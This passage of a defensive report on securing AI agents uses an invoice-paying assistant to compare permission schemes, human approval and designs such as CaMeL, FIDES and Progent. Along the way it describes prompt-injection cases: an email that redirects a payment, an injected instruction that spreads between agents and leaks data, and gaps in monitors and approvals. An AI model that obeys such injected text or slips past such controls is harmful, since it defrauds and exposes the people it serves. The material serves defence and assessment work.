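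Temporary, task-specific permissions are the usual answer, and some of the machinery already exists. A GitHub App, for instance, can issue tokens that expire after an hour and work only for named repositories and operations. The proposal by Parkinson and colleagues, elastic least privilege, goes further. The agent starts with a small baseline and can borrow more, within limits set by its owner, for a fixed time. Each loan draws on a budget that refills slowly, and the agent can see the price before it chooses a tool. The price per minute is

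cost = s × (sum of the weights of the borrowed permissions), with s = 1 / (1 − φ)

In the example, reading has a weight of 1 and writing a weight of 3. The forbidden combination is Meta's set of three properties, and φ is the share of them that the session already has. A session that has read untrusted text has one of the three, so φ = 1/3 and s = 1.5. A second property raises s to 3, and the issuer never grants the third.

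Suppose an agent has read public issues and must now repair public code. Permission to read the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Adding permission to write publicly brings in a second property, so the two permissions together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. In a simulated task, an agent that read for six minutes before taking write access, and returned both permissions when it finished, used 93 units and could write for only six minutes. Holding both permissions for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240 units.

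The design also accounts for the order of actions, which a permission list doesn't show. Opening a confidential file permanently marks the session, so later requests to publish fail even after the permission to read the file has expired. In a second simulation, an injected instruction got the agent to borrow access to eight private repositories before the budget ran out, but the agent could not publish their contents.

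Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the idea and have not tested whether real agents respond to the prices. The marking is cautious enough to block some legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public project, unless the owner grants an exception. The guarantees also hold only if every way the agent can act goes through the system that issues permissions, so they don't cover a password left on a shared drive. And because an attacker can copy a secret in seconds, granting access only briefly reduces exposure more than it reduces harm.

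Removing the invoice assistant's payment permission while it answers suppliers' questions is worth doing, but the gain would be modest. The assistant still needs that permission when it reads invoices, which is when a fraudulent one would reach it.

### Approval by habit

Both the Rule of Two and temporary permissions rely on a person to approve exceptions, and that person may approve them out of habit. According to Parkinson and colleagues, one vendor reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been reasonable.

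Yan's experiment is more informative because it included requests that users had grounds to refuse. Yan recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel, and analysed the results of 113 of them. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or announcing publicly that the user was away. One group reviewed each action individually. A second reviewed only the actions that a model flagged, which included all 7. The third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories of action, such as spending money.

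| Group | Unrequested actions blocked | Approval rate when asked about one |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every action | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Approves what a model refers | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Sets rules in advance | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote their own rules did worst. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. An "allow" rule permitted only 15 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Participants in all three groups still reported a strong sense of control.

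The study is limited by having a single author and no real money at stake, and Yan extended recruitment for the rule-writing group after the random assignment. The difference between that group and the one with model referrals was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Some of the unrequested actions were also harmless. Most people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and excluding that action lowers the first group's approval rate from 40% to about 32%. The sessions lasted around 11 minutes, which is too short to measure how months of prompts would affect a clerk. The results still suggest that human approval lets through some actions it should stop, even before people tire of the prompts.

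Yan's results support settling a few important questions in advance. The "never" rules blocked all 31 actions they covered, while "ask" rules let most through. With a ban on unregistered payees, the clerk doesn't have to decide whether to pay them and has fewer prompts to consider. For the remaining prompts, Parkinson and colleagues propose grouping related requests and explaining them with facts from the permission system rather than the agent's own account, which an attacker may have written.

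Requiring a clerk's approval can make a loss less likely, but the department shouldn't count it when calculating the blast radius. In the worst case, the clerk approves the harmful action, so the £50,000 limit has to hold even then.

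## Architectures that limit what a hijacked agent can do

A £50,000 limit on payments holds only if something outside the model enforces it. Several research groups have designed agents in which the surrounding software caps payments and also controls what can start a payment and where the account number may come from. The designers say these protections hold even if an attacker has completely fooled the model. None of these claims covers everything an owner would call an attack, so an assessor has to work out exactly what each one covers.

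### The reference monitor

The usual standard for a claim like this comes from James Anderson's 1972 report for the US Air Force. It describes a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks programs' attempts to use resources. The monitor must check every attempt, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

Suppose the accounts department lets the invoice assistant pay only bank accounts in the supplier register. If the bank portal password is still on the shared drive, an attacker can make a payment without invoking this rule. If the assistant's notes can still change the register, an attacker can tamper with the list that the rule relies on. If the rule is enforced by a language model that judges whether a payment looks legitimate, nobody can verify how it will respond to every possible email. A short program that compares an account number with a protected list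 can meet all of Anderson's conditions.

A reference monitor enforces a bad policy as faithfully as a good one, so the policy needs its own review.

### Six design patterns

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They think general-purpose agents built on the current kind of language model are unlikely to offer reliable security guarantees, so their patterns restrict what an agent can do. The table applies the patterns to the invoice assistant.

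| Pattern | How the assistant would work | What a hostile email could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns the clerk's request into a command from a fixed list and never sees the result | Nothing through the model, which doesn't read the email |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any mail | Change the contents of a planned call, such as an amount |
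| Map-reduce | A separate model with no tools reads each email and answers only whether it contains an invoice | Get itself counted as an invoice |
| Dual model | One model plans without seeing the mail, and another reads the mail but has no tools | Change the values that the reading model extracts |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | Change the values that the program handles |
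| Context minimisation | The harness deletes the clerk's request from the prompt once the model has turned it into a database query | Not addressed, because this pattern guards against hostile text in the request itself |

Map-reduce gives the sender of an email very little influence over what the agent does. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that looks for this month's invoices and forwards them to an accounting department. A malicious file can cause the reading model to mark it as an invoice, but the attacker could have achieved the same by supplying an invoice. Paying an invoice is harder to secure because the assistant needs an amount, which the reading model's yes-or-no answer can't supply. The assistant has to use one of the more permissive patterns, which leave the attacker some influence over the values.

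### Two models and a program

Simon Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023. A privileged model receives the clerk's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software between them stores the quarantined model's answers under names such as $AMOUNT. The privileged model can pass $AMOUNT to the payment tool without reading its value, so an instruction hidden in an email can't reach the model that holds the tools.

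The attacker can still choose the value. Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to pay Monday's invoice from the paper supplier. If a hidden line persuades the quarantined model that the supplier's account ends in 71, the payment tool will receive that number even though the plan is sound. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, addresses this by recording where each value came from, as *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains.

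1. The privileged model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, based only on the request and the descriptions of the tools:

```
email = find_email(sender="paper supplier", day="Monday")
bill = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account and amount", email)
schedule_payment(account=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email and labels it with its source and the people allowed to read it.
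3. The quarantined model extracts an account and an amount, and the interpreter labels both as coming from the email.
4. Before making the payment, the interpreter gives the proposed call and its labels to a policy, an ordinary Python function that allows or denies the call.

If the email contains the fraudster's line, the program still makes only one payment, but to the account ending in 71. A policy that refuses account numbers taken from emails will block that payment. It will also block payments to the supplier's real account, because that number came from an email too.

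Xiang and colleagues find that CaMeL's rule for money transfers in AgentDojo is too strict in some cases and too lax in others. Roughly, the rule requires that the recipient come only from the user and be allowed to see all the payment details. It is too strict when a user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email. It is too lax when a user asks the agent to pay Joe back for some flowers, because the agent may look up the price on the web and the rule doesn't check where the amount came from.

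The accounts department could fix the first problem by having the program take the account from the supplier register and by writing a policy that trusts the register. The amount still has to come from the invoice, so it needs a separate check against the purchase order. CaMeL can enforce these rules, but someone who knows the business has to write them.

### What CaMeL guarantees

According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL guarantees that an agent has control-flow integrity, meaning its actions stay within a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the plan the agent follows, but can't add a branch. Every tool call must also satisfy the policy. The guarantee assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, that the labels are correct and that the interpreter works as intended.

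CaMeL's protection of a single agent doesn't automatically extend to a group of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents and planted an instruction in a database that one of them read. Another agent included the resulting text in a message to the third, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and emailed private data to the attacker.

A plan can also be so broad that keeping the agent to it gives little protection. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes two successful attacks on a task in which the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that could carry out an instruction for each of its tools, so the file's author could choose which tools the agent used. Both attacks worked with CaMeL's policies switched off. CaMeL blocked every attack in the rerun with the policies on, but its utility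 fell sharply. An assessor of a product that "uses CaMeL" therefore needs to know which policies are active.

CaMeL checks its policies one call at a time, which makes rules about a whole run awkward to express. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the program starts. Their software models the program's possible runs and tests them against rules such as "no payment before a purchase-order check". The check rejects unsafe programs before the agent calls any tool, but it may also reject some safe ones because the model simplifies loops.

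### Labels for trust and secrecy

Microsoft's FIDES also tracks where data came from, but lets the agent choose its actions as it goes along instead of writing a full program first. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data a label with two parts. One part says whether the data is trusted, and the other lists the people who may read it. If the agent combines several pieces of data, the result is untrusted if any input was, and its permitted readers are those who could read every input:

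R(output) = R(x₁) ∩ R(x₂) ∩ … ∩ R(xₙ)

For example, if the clerk and the director may read a contract, and the clerk and a supplier may read a price list, only the clerk may read a text based on both.

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies that use these labels. One allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the call and its arguments come from trusted data. The other allows the agent to send information only if every recipient is permitted to read it. This second policy limits what a hijacked agent can leak, but it doesn't prevent the hijacking.

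If the agent added each email to its prompt, the first email would make everything after it untrusted, and the agent could no longer pay anyone. FIDES therefore stores untrusted data in variables that the planning model can use without reading. The planning model can also ask a quarantined model a limited question, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. Costa and colleagues argue that a yes or no carries too little information to deliver an injected instruction, so a policy could allow an action to depend on it. An attacker could still make the quarantined model give the wrong answer.

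The formal guarantee for confidentiality, called explicit secrecy, covers direct flows of data but not indirect ones. Suppose the assistant emails a supplier only if a confidential contract contains a penalty clause. Even if the email doesn't quote the contract, its arrival reveals that the clause exists. Costa and colleagues accept such leaks because preventing all of them would stop the agent from doing almost anything visible to outsiders after reading a secret.

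They tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. By their own count, 152 injections succeeded against the basic agent, 21 against FIDES without policy checks and none against FIDES with them. (AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes in the last case, which the researchers examined and rejected.) The protection reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed:

| Environment | Basic agent, no policy checks | Basic agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
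|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Using a better model, OpenAI's o1, recovered some of the loss, and FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Many of the remaining failures in banking were intentional, because the tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

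The zero result depends on how the researchers labeled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels matched the attacks by design. That works for a controlled experiment, but a company can't know which fields future attackers will use. If it labels the scanning tool's output as trusted and an update later corrupts the tool, FIDES will enforce its policies using a false label.

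The loss of utility depends heavily on the policy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) used the same enforcement software to compare the FIDES policy with one that set rules for individual actions and their arguments. Under the FIDES policy, attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time and the agent completed 33.2% of its ordinary tasks. Under the alternative, attacks succeeded 0.9% of the time and the agent completed 62.5% of its ordinary tasks.

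### Rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and checks each tool call against a policy before it runs. The policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to a tool depending on their arguments. A rule might allow the payment tool only for certain account numbers and for amounts up to £5,000. If no rule matches a call, Progent blocks it. Each rule applies to one call at a time, so the invoice assistant's weekly limit would need a separate check.

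A company can write permanent rules that take priority over everything else. For each task, a language model then writes the remaining rules from the user's request and revises them as the agent learns more. The revising model may read an attacker's text, so Shi and colleagues don't rely on its judgment alone. They use a solver, a program that settles logical questions, to compare the old and new policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

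A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change needs approval, so the set of permitted calls can't grow without it. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. It doesn't guarantee that the first policy was correct or that the approver will decide well. Progent also doesn't cover attacks that use only permitted calls or manipulate only the agent's text.

With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% for the undefended agent to 1.0% on AgentDojo, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench. Utility changed little on either benchmark. But the approver in these tests accepted every expansion of the policy, so the figures measure how well GPT-4o wrote and revised the rules, not how well monotonic confinement protects a company that sometimes refuses expansions. In a separate test on AgentDojo, a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, and no attack succeeded.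 Only 6% of updates needed approval, which is encouraging, though a reviewer in an experiment may be more careful than a busy employee.

### A comparison on smaller models

Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, reran several of these defences on AgentDojo with 15 open-weight models, most small enough to run on modest hardware. They also tested their own design, CapLite.

| Defence | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tasks completed with no attack | Tokens per run |
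|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 28.1% | 17,100 |

Progent and CaMeL failed in different ways. In Progent, the model writes the rules, so its mistakes can let attacks through. When the agent was under attack, the rules also blocked between 25% and 77% of the calls that would have changed something, so they were often both too strict and too lax. In CaMeL, the model writes the program, so its mistakes mostly prevent the agent from finishing the task. With one model, 68% of runs ended without a usable program.

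These results don't show how the defences perform with the best models, for which their designers mainly intended them. Xu and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and they have an interest in the success of CapLite. But the results suggest that a defence's published figures, obtained with a large model, may not hold when a company runs it on a cheaper one. In both model families that Xu and colleagues compared by size, though, the larger the model, the more often attacks on Progent succeeded.

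The attacks in the table all used one fixed template. This matters little for protections that hold whatever the model does, but more for Progent, because its revising model reads text that an attacker could tailor to it.

CapLite uses fixed code, not a model, to derive its policy from the tool descriptions. Before the model reads any untrusted data, it must commit to every tool call that changes something. The software then checks that each detail, such as a recipient or an amount, appears in the user's request. An attacker therefore can't add or redirect a payment, but the text of outgoing messages remains unprotected.

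CapLite can make the payment if the clerk types the account number and £1,840. If the clerk instead writes "pay the supplier invoices that came in this week", CapLite needs the clerk's input on the details, because they appear only in the emails. The guarantee is strong largely because the clerk has to do much of the work that the assistant was supposed to do.

### When the plan has to change

Xiang and colleagues think that fixed plans are too brittle for general-purpose agents. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to get last week's sales from a billing service, but the service has moved to a new address. An agent with a fixed plan can only repeat the failing request. Its designer could add a branch for this error, but can't foresee every error, and an attacker who controls the service's replies may be able to choose the branch. Policies have the same problem, since an agent investigating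 a crash may not know which files it needs until it has read the first error log.

One proposed architecture allows an agent's plan and policy to be revised during a task. An orchestrator, usually a language model, writes both, and an approver reviews them. An executor then turns the plan into actions, and an enforcer allows or blocks each one. If an action fails or returns something unexpected, the orchestrator can propose changes.

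Changing the plan during a task lets outsiders' text influence it again. Xiang and colleagues argue that some decisions about changes need a model, because no simple rule can determine whether a new web address is relevant to the task. They would limit the model's input and the decisions it makes. It might receive a structured description of the proposed change, without the web page that prompted it, and decide only whether the change serves the user's task. Other decisions need a person. If a clerk asks for all "urgent" emails, even a perfect model can't determine whether the clerk means emails marked as urgent or emails with a deadline tomorrow.

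Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that a system that uses a model for security decisions can't offer a complete formal guarantee. They aim to block crude attacks and make sophisticated ones require a lot of effort. Their case for the architecture as a whole rests on argument and examples, since this is a position paper.

An assessor can still separate what is guaranteed from what is only likely. If neither the model nor the clerk can change the list of payees or the weekly cap, those limits hold even if both judge a request badly. Any permission the approving model can grant is only as safe as that model's judgment, so the model needs testing against adaptive attacks. Human approval calls for the same caution, since participants in Yan's experiment approved at least 40% of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

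Xiang and colleagues also criticise Progent because the model that revises its policy reads unrestricted text from the environment. They don't account for the solver, which detects any attempt to expand the policy. Their criticism does apply if the company approves every expansion automatically.

The case for flexible plans is strongest for the general-purpose, fully autonomous agents that Xiang and colleagues have in mind. Most invoices go through the same few steps, so a fixed plan that refers exceptions to the clerk may be enough for the accounts department. A fixed plan doesn't work for a coding agent that has to run a test, read the result and decide what to try next.

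### Assessing a design

A reviewer should first establish whether a person or a model wrote the policy. If a person wrote it, the department can test it on requests whose correct outcome is known. For the invoice assistant, these could include a normal bill, a bill for ten times the usual amount, a registered supplier with new bank details and a genuine new supplier. The reviewer should record wrongly blocked payments as well as wrongly allowed ones, because staff may work around a rule that keeps stopping legitimate work. If a model writes a new policy for each task, the reviewer can examine only a sample, so the permanent rules have to prevent the worst losses.

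The assessor can test the assumptions by replacing the trusted behaviour of each part with hostile behaviour. In a CaMeL-style assistant, a script could replace the quarantined model and always return the fraudster's account number. If the payment goes through, the policy has failed. The assessor can test the labels by putting a harmless marked phrase in the inbox, the drive, the notes and a scanned invoice, and following each one through the system. A note should keep its label in a later run.

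The assessor also has to confirm that the control receives the actions it is meant to check. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) point out in *guardscope* that a control can evaluate only the actions that pass through the point where it is placed. The department can compare the bank's own list of payments with the control's log. Any payment on the bank's list that is missing from the log bypassed the control.

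Xu and colleagues used a related check on CapLite. A separate program used the records to work out what each run should have allowed, and it found no violations in 25,452 runs. This kind of audit can catch faulty enforcement, but it depends on complete records. The bank's list, by contrast, would also reveal a payment that the agent's software never recorded.

Ordinary attack tests still help find mistakes in the policy or the code. A result of zero successful attacks is easier to trust when the assessor can also explain which rule would stop a fully hijacked model.

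### Harm within the rules

Even if a policy is enforced perfectly, an attacker can still exploit whatever it permits. In one example from Costa and colleagues, an email can cause the agent to send an empty summary without affecting its choice of tools. A false summary for the clerk could do more damage. A stricter policy could block any message based on untrusted text, but then the assistant couldn't summarise the inbox.

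Some requests cannot be interpreted in a way that is both secure and useful. *The LLMbda Calculus* finds that four independently designed systems struggle with much the same few cases, including payments that follow instructions in a document. It attributes this to a general limit of information-flow defences. A label can show that an instruction came from a supplier's invoice, but not whether the supplier is honest. If a real supplier overcharges by £300, the account is still registered and the source is still correctly labelled. Catching the overcharge requires a comparison with the purchase order or a check by someone who knows what the company bought.

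Because of these gaps, a more robust model is still useful, since it may detect a suspicious request that the policy allows. The gaps are also a reason to keep the payment cap.

### What companies can use now

The simpler controls are now available as products. Toyoda and colleagues describe a growing range of agent gateways, which check traffic between a harness and its tools. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit makes a fixed policy decision on every tool call, and its Agent 365 service sends calls to registered tool servers through a gateway that enforces policy. The availability of these products doesn't show how many companies use them or how carefully those companies have written their policies.

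Designs that separate planning from untrusted data require more work from developers. Shi and colleagues note that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal architecture and that FIDES requires someone to label the data sources in advance. Both can also be expensive to run. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as an undefended GPT-4o agent on the median AgentDojo task. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports model costs of $5.40 with CaMeL and $76.07 with FIDES on 17 tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen.

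A company that can't rebuild its agent can still put a fixed rule in front of the payment tool, such as the register check in the invoice assistant's threat table.

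## Ratings, standards and assurance cases

The accounts department now has a threat table, a permission audit and a rule against paying unregistered accounts. Its directors and insurer are unlikely to read all of this and will want a rating or a certificate. Findings about the whole deployment seem a sounder basis for one than a benchmark score, although they share a difficulty with every other kind of security evidence.

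### What no observation can show

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues in *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) that one successful attack shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure. A system that has resisted every attack so far may still have a weakness that nobody has found.

Herley also argues that no observation can refute a claim that a security measure is necessary. Refuting the claim that every agent without an injection filter is insecure would require a secure agent that has no filter, and nobody could confirm that such an agent was secure. New attacks can therefore justify adding measures to a checklist, but no observation can justify removing one.

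The argument applies to threat models and audits as much as to benchmarks, but it doesn't rule out certification. Engineers certify bridges even though nobody can observe that a bridge will never fall. Agents differ from bridges in that attackers search for their weakest points, but the comparison still shows that a useful certificate can claim less than complete safety. "This assistant is secure" is too vague for any test to support. "This harness refuses payments to accounts outside the supplier register" is specific enough that a single forged request could refute it, and a reviewer who reads the short program that enforces the rule has a positive reason to believe the claim. A certificate can make specific claims like this one, as long as it also names the threats and assumptions they depend on.

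### The Common Criteria

Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating IT products, the vendor writes a security target that sets out the product and version, the threats, the assumptions about its operating environment, and the functions that counter the threats. A licensed laboratory examines the product against that document, and a national body issues the certificate. For common types of product, such as firewalls, buyers and vendors can agree on a reusable set of requirements, called a protection profile.

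A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. It may state an evaluation assurance level, from 1 to 7, which indicates how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how secure it is. Evaluators rate attacks by the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment they would take, and claim resistance only up to a certain level of effort. An agent's attack success rate alone does not show how much effort an attack would take.

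The system's best-known weakness is that people read the level and ignore the assumptions. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in 2002 for meeting a protection profile that assumed a well-managed community of non-hostile users and only casual attempts at attack. Jonathan Shapiro, then a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out that the certificate therefore meant little for a computer connected to the internet. The certificate was accurate, but a buyer who saw only "level 4" could easily have misunderstood it. A certificate for the invoice assistant would be similarly limited if it assumed that everyone sending it email was honest.

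Other weaknesses come from how the system operates. The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, so a strict laboratory may lose business. Evaluators spend much of their effort on documents. An evaluation can take so long that the vendor releases a new version before it ends, and a customer who installs a security patch may no longer be running the certified version. A procedure exists for extending a certificate to small changes, but it also takes work.

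Some agent projects publish updates every day, which makes certification harder. A certificate that named the model version would soon be out of date. One that covered only the payment rule, the register and the bank credential could remain valid through several model changes, because its claim wouldn't depend on the model's behaviour.

### How the AI Risk Quadrant scores agents

A rating based on public documents is much quicker to produce. Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026), in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, rate 100 agent products, from coding tools to voice agents, on three scales:

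- Attack surface (A), from 1 to 10, combines ten weighted factors, such as outside data (14%) and tool execution (15%). A factor gets extra points if someone has published an attack on that product. An agent with the lethal trifecta scores at least 4.8.
- Blast radius (B), from 1 to 10, combines six factors, including code execution, network access and access to credentials.
- Defence controls (D), from 0 to 15, gives up to 3 points each for input filtering, isolation, limits on actions, output filtering and monitoring.

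Adversa AI, the security company that publishes the method, limits a control's defence points according to the evidence for it. A control can earn 3 points only if outsiders can verify it, for example by reading its code or a published test. Vendor documentation with technical details earns at most 2, and a guess based on the product's architecture at most 1. An approval system that a user can switch off in one step also gets at most 1. All scores describe the default configuration.

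A product counts as highly exposed if A is at least 5 and as well defended if D is at least 7. The 100 agents fall into four groups:

| | Defence below 7 | Defence 7 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Attack surface 5 or above | 40% | 11% |
| Attack surface below 5 | 16% | 33% |

Coding agents and agents that operate a computer had the largest attack surfaces and blast radiuses and the weakest defences. Thirty-seven percent of the products did well on logging, which may help a company reconstruct a fraudulent payment afterwards, but poorly on the controls that prevent or limit harm.

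Only 17% of the defence points rest on what the project calls independent verification. In Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar*, project lead Eugene Neelou explains that this means evidence from public sources, as opposed to confidential vendor documents. The term doesn't necessarily mean that somebody tested the controls, though it suggests this. The remaining 83% may include controls that work well, but a buyer can't tell from public evidence and so has good reason to ask the vendor for more.

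Some of the other findings result partly from the method. Neelou and colleagues report that tool execution explains 76% of the variation in blast radius, but code execution alone makes up 20% of the blast radius score, and several of the score's other factors measure what tools can reach. Their estimate that sandboxing cuts remaining risk by a factor of about 2.6 also compares scores, not losses from real attacks.

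Adversa AI's press release for its rating, *AIRQ* (2026), describes the rating as independent and lists contributors from OWASP, NIST and other bodies. Their participation doesn't mean that their employers endorse the rating, and Adversa AI sells AI security, so it has an interest in how insecure agents look. AI systems collect the evidence and calculate the scores, and people review the results that the software flags. The company concedes that two raters could reach different base scores. It publishes the weights and formulas, so anyone can check its arithmetic.

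### A score that falls when the risk falls

The three scales also produce one headline number:

AIRQ score = B × (A × D/7 + 5) / (A + 5)

A higher score is meant to be better. It represents how much capability a company can take on, given the product's defences. When D is 7, the fraction equals 1 and the score equals the blast radius. With no defences, the score is 5B / (A + 5), so doubling the damage an undefended agent can do doubles its score.

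The formula gives a strange result for the invoice assistant. Suppose a rater scores its attack surface at 5 both before and after the permission audit. The audit reduces its blast radius from 5 to 2 and raises its defence score from 4 to 7.

Before: 5 × (5 × 4/7 + 5) / 10 ≈ 3.93

After: 2 × (5 × 7/7 + 5) / 10 = 2.00

Adversa AI recommends treating scores from 3 to 4 as "high risk" and scores below 3 as "critical risk". The audit lowered an attacker's maximum gain from £600,000 to £50,000, yet it moved the assistant into the "critical risk" category. Even with all 15 defence points, the assistant would score only 3.14.

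The method deliberately penalises limited capability, even in a well-defended agent, because it measures how much useful capability a product offers for its level of protection. That may be a reasonable measure for someone choosing a product to build on, but "critical risk" is the wrong label for a low score. The accounts department would do better to ignore the overall score and use the separate scales as a list of questions for the vendor.

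### Fifty-five pass rates

*Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different composite, with 55 metrics in four groups: 10 for the model, 14 for interaction, 9 for operation and 22 for basic security. The authors, who work for the telecoms company China Mobile, submitted it in July as an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet.

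Each metric is a pass rate, the number of test cases the agent passes divided by the total. A case that times out counts as a failure. The assessor multiplies each rate by 100, takes a weighted average within each group, and then takes a weighted average of the four group scores. Assessors may adjust the weights to suit the agent and its industry.

The list goes well beyond prompt injection to include metrics on memory poisoning, leaks between users, emergency shutdown and tampering with one tool's output before it reaches the next. But it also mixes very different things. In the basic group, equal weighting makes a metric on visible AI labels and official registration count as much as one on memory poisoning.

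Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and submission gives it no official standing. This one is an individual proposal that no IETF working group has adopted, as its file name shows. It expires on 6 January 2027 unless its authors renew it, and under its status notice, people should cite it only as work in progress. A vendor who advertised an "IETF security score" based on this draft would be misleading its customers.

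The weights also need correcting. Chen's slides, *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents*, give the four groups weights of 23%, 27%, 25% and 27%, which add up to 102%, so a perfect agent would score 102 out of 100. The slides report scores of 9.09 for OpenClaw and 57.06 for another agent, Hermes. The extra two points don't change either agent's rating, but they could change the rating of a product near a boundary.

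### How an average hides a fatal flaw

Suppose the invoice assistant passes 90% of the tests on every metric except indirect injection, where it fails them all. With equal weights, the interaction group scores

(13 × 90 + 0) / 14 ≈ 83.6

and the overall score is

(90 + 83.6 + 90 + 90) / 4 ≈ 88.4

An assistant that obeys every hostile email would score well inside the draft's "low risk" band, which starts at 80, because indirect injection makes up only about 1.8% of the total (one fourteenth of one quarter). That metric would need more than 11% of the total weight for the failure to bring the score below 80.

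Han and colleagues partly foresaw this. Their lowest risk level also requires that the agent have no high-risk or medium-risk defects, and an agent with a high-risk defect must go offline. In this example, only that rule provides any protection, since the average provides none. But the rule needs tightening. The scoring section doesn't explain how to grade a defect, and if the rule is read literally, an agent with a score of 88 and a high-risk defect fits none of the three levels.

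A rule of minimum requirements makes the idea explicit. If xᵢ is the result on requirement i and mᵢ the lowest acceptable result, then

the agent passes only if xᵢ ≥ mᵢ for every i

A second assistant that passes 82% of the tests on every metric averages 82, below the first assistant's 88.4. If each metric has a minimum of 80, the second assistant passes and the first fails. Setting a minimum for each type of defence would also help with the AI Risk Quadrant, where an agent can reach the threshold of 7 defence points with full marks for filtering inputs and outputs, one point for monitoring, and none for isolation or limits on actions.

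Requiring a minimum score on every metric also has problems. Suppose an agent is good enough on all 55 metrics, but each test has a 1% chance of wrongly failing it. If the errors are independent, the agent passes every test only 0.99⁵⁵ ≈ 58% of the time. Repeating failed tests until they pass removes this problem, but also most of the rule's value. Minimums can also lock in the wrong priorities, since every vendor will aim only to meet them. Herley's ratchet applies too, because it is easier to argue for a fifty-sixth requirement than against one.

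These are reasons to keep the list short. The accounts department might require three or four rules that protect its money and documents, then use averages or rankings to choose between products that meet them. For a rule in the harness, 80% is also far too low, because a rule doesn't work if one forged request in five gets a payment to an unregistered account.

### Where official work stands

If a standards body published minimum requirements for agent security, companies would not have to invent their own. The US government has started several projects that could lead to such requirements.

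In a request for information on agent security, which closed to comments on 9 March 2026, NIST asked how to assess a particular agent, what documentation model developers could give to the companies that build on their models, and how patching an agent differs from patching ordinary software. Answers to the last two questions would help a buyer decide how much of an earlier assessment still holds after an update.

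In February 2026, CAISI launched an initiative on agent standards. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three aims: industry-led standards, with US leadership in international bodies; open-source protocols for agents; and research on agent security and identity. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, the initiative is meant to help companies adopt agents with confidence and agents work securely on their users' behalf. An assessor can't test an agent against an ambition like this.

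NIST's control overlays are closer to something an auditor could use. NIST maintains a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, and an overlay selects controls from it and adapts them to one kind of system. A NIST concept paper from August 2025 proposed overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. An overlay lists controls for an organisation to consider, but someone still has to check that they work in a given deployment.

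NIST also runs a consortium with companies and universities. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* reports that the consortium's task groups cover testing and measurement methods for AI, though none is specifically about agents.

CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. In August, Congress began asking why the centre's reports on AI systems had stopped appearing. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

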